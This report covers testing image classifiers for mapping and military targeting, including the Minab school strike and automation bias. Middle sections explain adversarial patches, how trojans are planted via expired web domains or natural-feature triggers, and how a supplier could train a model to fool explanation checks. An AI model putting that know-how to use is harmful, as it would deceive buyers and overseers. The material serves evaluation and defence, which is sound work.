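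They then applied the method to a map of nitrogen dioxide pollution in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more and is harder to predict. Weighted error estimates were typically 15 to 35% lower than unweighted ones, so testing only where data are available can also make a system look worse than it is. Nobody knows the true error across Germany, so this case illustrates the method but doesn't confirm that it works. The weighting also reduced the effective sample size to 63, so the estimate was about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

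### The area of applicability

Weighting the test data cannot make up for kinds of places missing from them, but mapmakers can mark such places. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average.

To find it, the software first puts all predictors, such as temperature and rainfall, on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model. For each new location k it then computes the dissimilarity index

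DIₖ = dₖ / d̄,

where dₖ is the distance to the nearest training point and d̄ is the average distance between training points. Both are distances between lists of predictor values, not distances on the ground. In an example that Meyer and Pebesma give, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. An index of 0 means that the location has the same predictor values as a training point.

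To set a limit, the software computes the index for every training point, measuring the distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. Meyer and Pebesma set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside that limit was close to the cross-validation error, while the error outside it was considerably higher. *waywiser* (2023) describes a later version that sets the limit at the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this version to features from pretrained satellite models, with folds made of blocks 10 degrees wide.

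The limit depends on the folds. Random folds put similar points in both the training and test data, so the limit is strict and the area small. Spatial folds give a larger area, usually with a higher error. A developer who quoted the low error from random folds with the large area from spatial folds would overstate the map's accuracy.

A location inside the area of applicability can still get a wrong label. The index compares only the predictors that the model receives. If none of them shows whether a forest has been thinned by loggers, the index may rate a thinned forest and an untouched one as equally similar to the training data. The relationship between predictors and labels can also change. Bare red soil may mean recent clearing in one district and a ploughed field in the next, but the index is the same for both. The index also cannot reveal wrong reference labels or a shortcut that the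 model has learned. If a launcher detector has learned to recognise fenced compounds instead of launchers, the index will still rate a new fenced compound as similar to the training data.

The index also measures the distance to only the nearest training point, so one unusual example can bring a whole region inside the limit. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also calculates how densely the training points surround a location.

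### Sampling the finished map

Wadoux and colleagues and Linnenbrink and colleagues agree that the best way to measure a map's accuracy is to check the finished map at a probability sample of locations. Testers choose these locations by chance, in such a way that every location can be selected and the chance of selecting each sampled one is known. Some will lie next to training plots and others far from them, in about the same proportions as on the whole map. Testers therefore don't need to leave gaps between training and test locations or correct for the similarity of neighbouring places. Probability samples are hard to obtain in practice because many sites are remote or closed to visitors, and most large ecological databases contain whatever people happened to collect.

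A probability sample also lets analysts correct the mapped area of each class. Four earlier maps of the Făgăraș Mountains gave areas of old-growth or similar forest ranging from 20,865 to 64,146 hectares. Differences in definition probably explain part of that range, but counting pixels would give the wrong area even with a single definition, because false alarms and misses rarely cancel out.

Suppose a map of 100,000 square kilometres marks 1,000 as cleared forest. Inspectors check random locations in both parts of the map. They confirm clearing at 80% of the locations marked as cleared, and find missed clearing at 0.5% of the others. The estimated cleared area is

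1,000 × 0.80 + 99,000 × 0.005 = 800 + 495 = 1,295 square kilometres.

The map correctly marked only 800 of those 1,295 square kilometres as cleared, a recall of 62%, even though 99.3% of its labels were correct. Checking only the places marked as cleared would have put the cleared area at 800 square kilometres.

Inspectors usually check more locations in the rare class than its share of the area would justify, so they have to keep the two classes separate in the calculation. Suppose they checked 200 locations marked as cleared and 1,000 others, and found clearing at 160 of the first group and 5 of the second. Pooling the results would give 165 out of 1,200, which would put the cleared area at an absurdly high 13,750 square kilometres.

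With those numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the correct estimate runs from about 860 to 1,730 square kilometres. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the five missed clearings, each of which represents 99 square kilometres. The labels at those five locations are worth checking again, because inspectors who mistook intact forest for cleared land at one location in 200 would add the same 495 square kilometres even if the map had missed nothing.

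The sample gives an accuracy estimate for the map as a whole. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that a single accuracy figure for a global map hides differences between continents and climates. To learn how accurate the map is in one district, an official needs enough sampled locations there.

### Holding out events, sites and sensors

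In disaster and defence imagery, the nearest neighbour of a test example is often another picture of the same object. The drone photographs of the Peruvian community overlapped by 80%, so one roof could appear in many of them. Satellites also photograph the same military base repeatedly. A random split would put some pictures of a roof or a launcher in the training set and others in the test set. Developers should keep all pictures of an object on one side of the split, along with any crops, mirrored copies or synthetic images made from them.

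Future cases can differ from the training data in ways other than geographic distance, so developers should choose what to hold out for testing based on what will be new when people use the system.

| Intended use | What the test should hold out |
|---|---|
| The rest of a city after analysts have labelled part of it | Whole districts of that city |
| The next hurricane, before anyone has labelled images of it | All images of whole disasters |
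| Military bases that are not in the archive | All images of whole bases, from every date |
| A new satellite or drone camera | All images from one sensor |

When testing a classifier on a new sensor, it helps if other sensors have photographed the same sites, because the tester can then separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of the place. Nobody could isolate the sensor's effect in the US Air Force test that General Simpson described. A buyer who expects to use a new sensor at new sites also needs a test in which both are new.

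Like spatial cross-validation, these tests can understate how accurate a system will be in use. HASTE, for example, depends on labels from the new image, so a test that withheld them would understate its accuracy. The tester should supply about as many labels as a relief team will have time to make.

The number of held-out events also limits what a test can show. The xBD collection has hundreds of thousands of buildings but only 19 disasters, so it offers at most 19 trials of how a model performs in a new disaster. Meyer and Pebesma make the same point about field data from a few clusters, which contain little independent information about what happens between distant places. Testers should report results separately for each disaster and, within each disaster, for buildings whose condition differs from their neighbours'.

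Target weighting is harder in these fields because it requires knowing the conditions in which the system will be used. Brenning and Suesse acknowledge that this is difficult when conditions keep changing or events are rare and extreme. An army cannot know how much of the next war will take place in snow, but it can measure the error rate in each condition and calculate the overall rate for several plausible mixtures. If a detector misses 10% of vehicles on clear ground and 50% in snow (invented figures), it would miss 14% overall with snow in a tenth of the images and 30% with snow in half of them. If the archive has no snow images, the tester can only report that the detector is untested in snow.

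## Deliberate deception of image classifiers

A detector's overall error rate depends on the mix of conditions it meets. An opponent, unlike the weather, can change that mix to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 5% of launchers in the open, 10% in shade and 60% under netting, and these conditions make up 80%, 18% and 2% of the test images (invented figures). Its reported miss rate is 7%. If the opponent puts netting over every launcher, the miss rate rises to 60%, although the detector has not changed.

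The Pentagon's AI office treated accidental and deliberate changes separately in testing. Jane Pinelis, an official there, told a 2022 workshop that robustness tests cover natural changes and resilience tests cover an adversary's actions, according to the National Academies' summary, *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

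An opponent can interfere at several points between the scene and the label.

| Method | Where it enters | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The scene, before the sensor records it | An ordinary alert, possibly with a high score |
| Camouflage | The scene | No alert, or the wrong type of vehicle |
| Printed pattern designed against a model | The scene | Usually no alert, though a person may still see the vehicle |
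| Tampered training data or model | Training or supply | Normal results until a chosen cue appears |

### Decoys and camouflage

A good decoy has the features that define the target, so even a classifier that does not rely on shortcuts may label a plywood launcher "launcher". In the two-stage search described earlier, 81 launchers and 100 false alarms passed both checks. Adding 200 decoys that pass as often as real launchers would produce 162 more false alarms and reduce precision from 45% to 24%. Human review helps less than usual, because a decoy that fools the classifier may fool the analyst too.

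Camouflage can hide a vehicle completely or just make it hard to identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of real photographs showing seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or multispectral covers (meant to work against other sensors as well as ordinary cameras). Most were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicle is still easy to find in them. The main difficulty is telling similar vehicles apart when the covers hide their distinguishing details. In overhead images, where a vehicle may span only a few pixels, netting could hide it completely, but these photographs can't show how often that would happen.

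Armies used dummy tanks and netting to fool human photo interpreters long before image classifiers existed. People also label the training images, so their mistakes are likely to carry over to the model. A specially computed pattern is of little use to an army if a cheap method such as a tarpaulin works better, and Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that such methods are the baseline for judging more sophisticated ones.

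### Printed patterns on a screen and in the open

An adversarial patch is a pattern that a program has adjusted to make a model fail. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors, but this program keeps the weights fixed and changes the pattern to increase the errors. This is easiest with full access to the model. Without it, the attacker has to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

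Adversarial patches can be very effective when researchers paste them into digital images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that such patches cut a car detector's mean average precision from 56% to between 6% and 11%. However, random patterns also cut it to between 20% and 40%, so adding any pattern at all caused much of the loss.

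A printed patch also has to survive the camera. If it is s metres wide and has R cells across, and each image pixel covers g metres of ground, then the number of pattern cells per pixel along one side is

ρ = Rg / s.

When a 2-metre patch with 256 cells along each side is photographed at 5.6 cm per pixel, each pixel spans about 7 cells in each direction (ρ ≈ 7). The camera averages those cells together, so the fine detail disappears. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, the whole patch would be less than seven pixels wide.

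The strongest field evidence that patches can work comes from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They printed patterns, placed them on or around three full-size cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up in a side street and 60 metres up in a car park. The detector's scores fell by 25 to 85%, depending on the car and the conditions. Patterns on the roof worked best outdoors, although patterns around the car had worked best in on-screen tests. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites this trial and repeats its numbers, so it doesn't report a second trial.

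A classifier can still detect a car after its score falls. For example, a 25% drop from 0.90 leaves 0.68, which still raises an alert at a threshold of 0.5. Du and colleagues also designed their patterns using images of the same two places, and an opponent may not have such images. They did not print random patterns for comparison. In their digital test of the car park, random patterns lowered scores by an average of 51%, compared with 88% for the best designed patterns.

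Hartnett and colleagues got the opposite result in the Mojave Desert. They ran four versions of a detector on 22 drone video sequences of a Jeep, mostly filmed from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and called the physical patches "entirely ineffective". Their drone flew higher, and they had designed the patches using other image collections, which may explain the difference. They judged some results by eye and caution that they did not explore the possible conditions systematically.

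### A physical test from 2026

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) examined the effect of height more closely. They designed vehicle decals using only colours measured from their own printer, and tested them first in simulated drone images. The table shows how often a vehicle-mapping model missed a vehicle it had found without the decal. The attacker had full access to this model, and the camera pointed almost straight down.

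| Simulated height | Vehicles found without the decal | Share lost with the decal |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

The decals hardly worked on object detectors, even in simulation. The success rate never exceeded 2.6% after subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size. A demonstration on a single image can also mislead. In the same study, across 24 simulated views from directly above, one printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded 42% of the time, while patterns tailored to each image always succeeded. An attacker who has to print the decal before the drone arrives can't tailor it to the image the drone will take.

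For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. They calculated the equivalent flying height from the vehicle's size in the picture. In the 21 pairs within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. With no successes in 21 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%. The test therefore doesn't rule out the 12.1% success rate they quote from simulation.

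The true limit may be higher, because the 21 pairs show only seven poses, each under three kinds of lighting. If only the poses count as independent trials, the same formula gives 35%. At closer range, one of two usable pairs succeeded. The test used real ink and a real camera, but it was not a field trial because nobody flew over a full-size vehicle.

Attacks were far more effective in other small-scale tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for camouflage projected onto a 3D-printed car 18 cm long. The test used too few images for the usual accuracy measure, and using a projector in a laboratory avoided the problems of paint, weather and distance.

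Hiding an object also seems easier than making a model give it a particular false label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printable hull patterns against camera systems that detect hostile uncrewed boats. Patterns designed with full access to the model hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images and from a large one in 8 of 35. None of 420 attempts changed a hostile label to a benign one. Many of those attempts probably reused the same images, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials.

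### Tampering before the model arrives

Someone who supplies training data or a finished model can plant a backdoor, also known as a trojan. For example, a supplier might add pictures of launchers with a certain roof marking and label them "lorry". The model then learns to treat the marking as evidence for "lorry". An ordinary test won't reveal the backdoor unless the test images contain the marking, because such models perform normally on other inputs (*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, 2025).

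*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an attacker can plant a trojan in a model. Some large image collections are spread over many web domains, and an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures stored there. Employees with legitimate access can alter data or weights directly. An attacker can also use a natural feature, such as a red car, as the trigger instead of an added mark, by mislabelling pictures that contain the feature and leaving the pictures themselves unchanged.

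There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues say that most public cases are academic demonstrations, and that running TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This result is only partly reassuring, because the methods can miss a backdoor. Attackers have uploaded models that run malicious code, but these did not rely on hidden triggers.

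### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started work on TrojAI in 2020. Competing teams wrote programs to detect whether a finished model contained a trojan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built collections of clean and tampered models and ran the programs on models the teams had not seen. The programs generally had to work without the original training data, because a model's buyer often cannot get it.

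The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and tampered models. It is fast and works best on small models when there are similar ones for comparison, but in large networks the differences become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would activate a trojan. Suppose a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign most images to a given class, and finds that "tank", "launcher" and "bus" need patches covering about 10% of the image while "lorry" needs only 1% (invented figures). The "lorry" patch may be a trojan's trigger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, although it needs much more computation.

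A classifier can produce suspicious results without having been sabotaged. TrojAI researchers found that models also develop "natural" trojans from accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An opponent can exploit these weaknesses just as well as planted ones, so a buyer should investigate either way.

Detection methods that worked on one kind of model often failed on another. Weaker backdoors, which work only some of the time, could also be harder to find. In one test on language models, the four best detection programs scored perfectly on the official test set, but their results on 12 models with weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In another test on language models, weaker backdoors typically reduced detection performance only slightly. Nobody has found a reliable way to remove a backdoor while preserving the model's normal performance,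 so a buyer who finds one may have to discard the model.

Even when a program recovers a trigger, people may not recognise it. TrojAI researchers entered a competition based on an image classifier with 16 planted trojans. Their software reconstructed the triggers as pictures, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each one from eight descriptions. For the 12 triggers that competitors knew in advance, recognition ranged from 92% for a clownfish to 3% for an apple, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

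### How much the defences help

Using several types of sensor makes deception harder. A plywood decoy launcher may look real to a camera but lack the heat of an engine or the radar reflection of metal. However, attackers can deceive other sensors too. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) cites attacks on infrared, multispectral and radar recognition, and *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack in which four 30 cm metal reflectors mislead radar from any direction. Combining sensors helps most when deceiving one makes it harder to deceive another.

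Movement can provide similar evidence. If a boat looks like a fishing vessel but heads straight for a warship at high speed, software can flag the contradiction. An attacker who has disguised the hull with paint may be unable to disguise the boat's movement without giving up the attack.

Adversarial training adds deceptive images with correct labels to the training data. It protects best against patterns like those in the added images, but an opponent can design different ones. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), an attack on one detector still succeeded 75.6% of the time after adversarial training.

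Checks on data origin protect against tampering but not against decoys. For each approved file, a developer can record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose pictures swapped on an expired domain, but not a picture that was already false when the developer approved it or a wrong label from a trusted employee. Someone also needs to check a sample of the labels independently.

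### Whether explanations reveal tampering

An attribution map of an ordinary image can't highlight a backdoor's trigger, because the image doesn't contain it. An analyst could therefore study thousands of sensible maps from a tampered model without learning anything about its backdoor. This is an extreme case of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found with shortcuts unknown to the user.

A saliency map may not highlight a deceptive pattern even when the pattern is in the picture. Shrestha and colleagues studied their decals with Grad-CAM and found that the decals suppressed the evidence for "vehicle" beneath them and were not highlighted themselves. A decal would therefore tend to look blank on the map, much like empty ground. Covering the decal and running the model again would be a better test, but somebody must first notice that the model has missed a vehicle.

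A dishonest supplier could also manipulate the explanations by training the model to recognise the partly covered images that occlusion and LIME use. The model would respond to those images as a model without the hidden trigger would, but still use the trigger on real images. The buyer would then get a reassuring map that shows little about the model's normal behaviour. Realistic edits make this manipulation more difficult because they are harder to recognise. The buyer should choose the edits and keep them secret from the supplier.

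### Ships, loggers and polluters

People who break environmental rules also want to avoid detection, but they often don't need to fool a classifier. Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a crew that wants to fish illegally can switch the transmitter off. Software can find ships in radar images and compare them with the broadcasts. A ship without a matching broadcast is worth checking, but it may be a small boat that isn't required to carry a transmitter.

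Loggers can remove single trees under a closed canopy, where a satellite may detect little change. An oil company could avoid detection by releasing methane at night, because the satellite instruments described earlier rely on reflected sunlight. These releases would not count as misses in the recall figures. If the number of detected leaks fell after an agency began sending warnings, the companies might have repaired their equipment or changed the timing of their releases. Night-time measurements or unannounced visits could show which had happened, but a more accurate classifier running on the same daytime images could not.

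## Human review, stale data and the speed of operations

How well human review protects against a classifier's errors depends on how many of them the reviewer catches. Armed forces often answer doubts about a classifier by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but that alone doesn't show how many errors get through. In an invented example, a detector raises 100 alerts, 20 of them false. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alerts lets two through, while one who rejects 10% lets 18 through.

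### What a reviewer needs

Review worked at Dekle Beach after Hurricane Helene, where the drone team judged the classifier's labels invalid and withheld them. The team had time to inspect the labels before anyone relied on them, could see the errors by comparing each label with the house in the picture, and had the authority to send emergency managers nothing.

Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. Confirming a methane plume takes about 26 minutes. If checking a military target took as long, 1,000 targets would need 433 hours of work, or about 54 people each working one eight-hour shift. A large headquarters could assign 54 people, but a cell of 20 could not do the work in a day on top of its other duties.

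The reviewer also needs evidence that did not pass through the system under review. People who read the same out-of-date record will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, so having more of them sign off adds little.

A reviewer who can click "reject" has authority only if the objection reaches whoever approves the strike and changes the record so that the same target does not come back the next day.

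An analyst reviewing a detector's alerts can see that a box marked as a launcher contains a lorry, but a launcher that the detector missed has no box to review. Reviewing alerts can therefore raise precision but not recall. It may even lower recall if analysts trust the boxes and stop searching the rest of the image.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can make a capable reviewer perform poorly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. In some versions, participants received advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew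 the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer more credulous, although a comparison between different people can't establish this. The participants were members of the public with no training in target identification and nothing at stake.

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers notice when a system is wrong. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with software that detects cyberattacks on drones. They divided 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning into three equal groups. Each person judged the same 20 alerts, of which the software had got 14 right and six wrong. The researchers chose alerts on which the software's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

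One group saw only the software's verdict. A second had a dashboard showing which measurements had influenced the verdict, what change would have reversed it, and what would happen if the user altered a value. A third could get the same information by asking a chatbot. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after using the interface.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
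|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct decision when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 14 (calculated) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 6 (calculated) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

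Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but those using the chatbot scored only one percentage point above the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict from the software. They were also the most likely to abandon their own judgement. When the software disagreed with a correct first decision, they kept that decision only 11% of the time.

The two calculated rows assume that people either accepted or rejected each verdict. If so, the dashboard led people to accept more of the right verdicts but no more of the wrong ones. Dashboard users gave up correct decisions more often than people who saw only the verdict, so some of them presumably also caught errors they had missed at first. The chatbot group accepted slightly more wrong verdicts than the other two groups.

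The chatbot and the dashboard used the same evidence, so the difference may have come from the presentation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent text made advice easier to accept without checking. Users rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), but their ratings for understanding differed by only 0.10.

The study is small, and its significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't show that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The test statistics for agreement and self-reliance also look too large for 57 people whose scores varied so much, perhaps because the researchers counted several measurements from each person separately. The alerts concerned network traffic and flight data instead of pictures, and the participants may not have been working drone operators.

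Nguyen and colleagues propose making users match the system's claim to specific evidence before they can confirm it, but they did not test this. The experiment did include a weaker safeguard, asking people to commit to their own answer first, but people still dropped correct answers.

### More targets, and less time for each

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, lets a small staff handle many more targets. One officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with it, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. CSIS reports that a cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help, ten times as many as it could have struck before the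 system existed.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, provides the best support for CSIS's view that this speed need not reduce rigour. He said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software cut the collecting in a 100-minute task from 97 minutes to 10, an analyst could spend 30 minutes on analysis instead of three and finish in 40 minutes.

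Katrina Manson, the reporter whose book CSIS draws on, thinks the opposite is happening. She told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify and cross-check. She described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target.

These views are compatible, because commanders can spend the time that software saves on checking or on more targets. Manson's example comes from one soldier, and neither she nor CSIS gives a count of errors. But the preparations for the Iran war, described below, suggest that commanders used most of the time saved to strike more targets sooner.

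Dividing the day by the number of strikes understates the time available to review each target. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla calculates that 500 strikes a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each one. That assumes one person handles the targets one after another, but many people work at once, and they can prepare fixed targets months or years before a war. Reviewers could therefore have had far more than three minutes per target, which makes the failure to check old records harder to excuse.

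Fast software can also create more work for the people who check it. In a 2025 US Air Force test, software produced ten plans for attacking a target in about 8 seconds, while human crews produced three in about 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the tests, said that not all of the software's plans were viable. It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An officer who knows the weapon can spot that mistake, but has to read each of the ten plans closely to do so.

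### Language models between the detections and the officer

An officer who opens a yellow box can see the picture that produced it. Language models add another layer, which Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. In one example published by Palantir, another company's AI system detects objects, Maven Smart System imports the detections, and an assistant answers questions about them. CSIS quotes an anonymous NGA official who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. Manson similarly reports about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, but the two accounts may share a source. Neither includes how many of the targets were correct.

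The officer may then read a sentence instead of looking at a picture. Suppose the assistant writes, "The site is a naval facility with regular vehicle traffic." That sentence could combine twelve detections from last week with a database entry from 2013. It omits each record's date, location and source, so the old entry reads like a current observation.

A summary can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. If two intelligence reports rely on the same satellite image, an assistant might present them as independent sources that agree. It might also write "vehicles are present" both for a detection scored 0.55 and for one scored 0.95. The officer can correct for these problems only if the software links every statement to the records behind it, with their dates and scores, and somebody opens the links.

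For investigators, the system should save the officer's question, the full answer and the model version along with the links, because the same question in different words may get a different answer. Model versions can also become unavailable quickly. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, the model behind these functions, within six months. An investigator who repeated an officer's question after the change could be using a different company's model.

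Reviewers can use the log to check whether the cited records exist and support the statement. Before a strike, this is more useful than knowing what inside the model produced the answer, which even a complete log would not show. The model's written reasons are also an unreliable guide to what produced it.

Language models could also improve traceability by finding records that people overlook. Given a set of coordinates, an assistant could list all analyst comments about the building there and point out contradictions. It can do this only for databases it can search, and the most important comment about Minab was in a database that had no connection to the target list. CSIS bases its description of the language-model tools on Palantir's documents and demonstrations, and cites no test of whether users can trace an answer back to its evidence.

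### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

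The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and signs of the change had been visible for years. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported in March that US Central Command received Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target.

| Date | Evidence about the site | What happened to the target record |
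|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound | – |
| 2016–2017 | Images show a fence, new walls and a separate entrance | No correction |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No correction |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool | No correction, because the tool has no link to the target database |
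| After 2019 | Others review the building several more times | No correction |
| Before the strike | Automatic alerts warn that records of Iranian targets need checking | Commanders approve strikes anyway |

The images from 2013 and 2016 come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The account of the analyst's note comes from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg story. At least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks about images have historically not been connected to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office said MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is in use but years behind schedule,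 and MIDB remains the authoritative source.

A confidence score does not correct for the age of a record. If a share q of listed sites changes use each year, the share that has changed after t years is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2% a year, about 2% of records, or 20 in a list of 1,000, would be wrong after ten years even if every record was correct when written.

Updating target information takes a long time. When the United States refreshed several thousand targets in North Korea from 2017, updating the critical information took more than a year. Before the Iran war, analysts checked mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes sense if the main worry is a launcher that moves overnight, but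 it can miss a building that has become a school.

According to the same CNN report, the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for information that needed rechecking, but senior commanders set them aside. Straight Arrow News reports that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. A better warning would have done little to prevent this part of the failure unless it could also stop the target from going forward.

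The Pentagon had also weakened an independent check by its civilian-harm specialists, who map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest safer ways to strike it. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Officials told Bloomberg that the specialists were also left out of the planning, so more staff alone might not have helped. It is uncertain whether a review would have identified the school.

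### Whether anyone vetted the target

US doctrine also includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials check the intelligence behind a target, including new images and disagreements about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it remains unclear whether the command started formal vetting.

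The remedy depends on whether anyone vetted the site. If nobody did, the obvious fix is to make vetting compulsory. If somebody did and the school passed, the vetting itself failed, perhaps because the reviewers used the same old image or could not see the 2019 note. Several people had already reviewed the building without correcting its record, so one more review might not have caught the error either.

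Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could already barely find people for it in 2017. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. These conclusions concern the duty to verify and do not depend on whether AI was involved.

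The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by autumn. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* later said that officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest.

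Almost everything known about the investigation therefore comes from anonymous officials, mostly through Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times. Many other articles repeat those three outlets' reporting, so the number of articles that include a detail is a poor measure of how well it has been confirmed.

### What is not established about AI's part

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. The staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials could not say why. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of the hours it used to take.

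This is evidence of automation bias, but the staff seem to have trusted the software to do a check it may never have been designed to do. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both the officials and the company could be right, because a program can work as designed while its users assume it does something else.

The officials' account and CNN's do not necessarily conflict. The officials describe staff waiting for a warning, while CNN describes commanders ignoring one, and these may be different people. CNN's sources also did not say that the alerts appeared in Maven. If the alerts appeared in another program, staff looking at Maven might not have seen them.

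Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames the people who studied the images and maintained the target lists. Newser's summary of the article adds that current AI tools are less involved with fixed military sites than with other targets. Semafor's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is speculative, because a classifier would have needed a recent image and would have had to recognise a school beside a base. There is reason to doubt that it would have recognised the school, since some damage classifiers judged houses by their neighbours.

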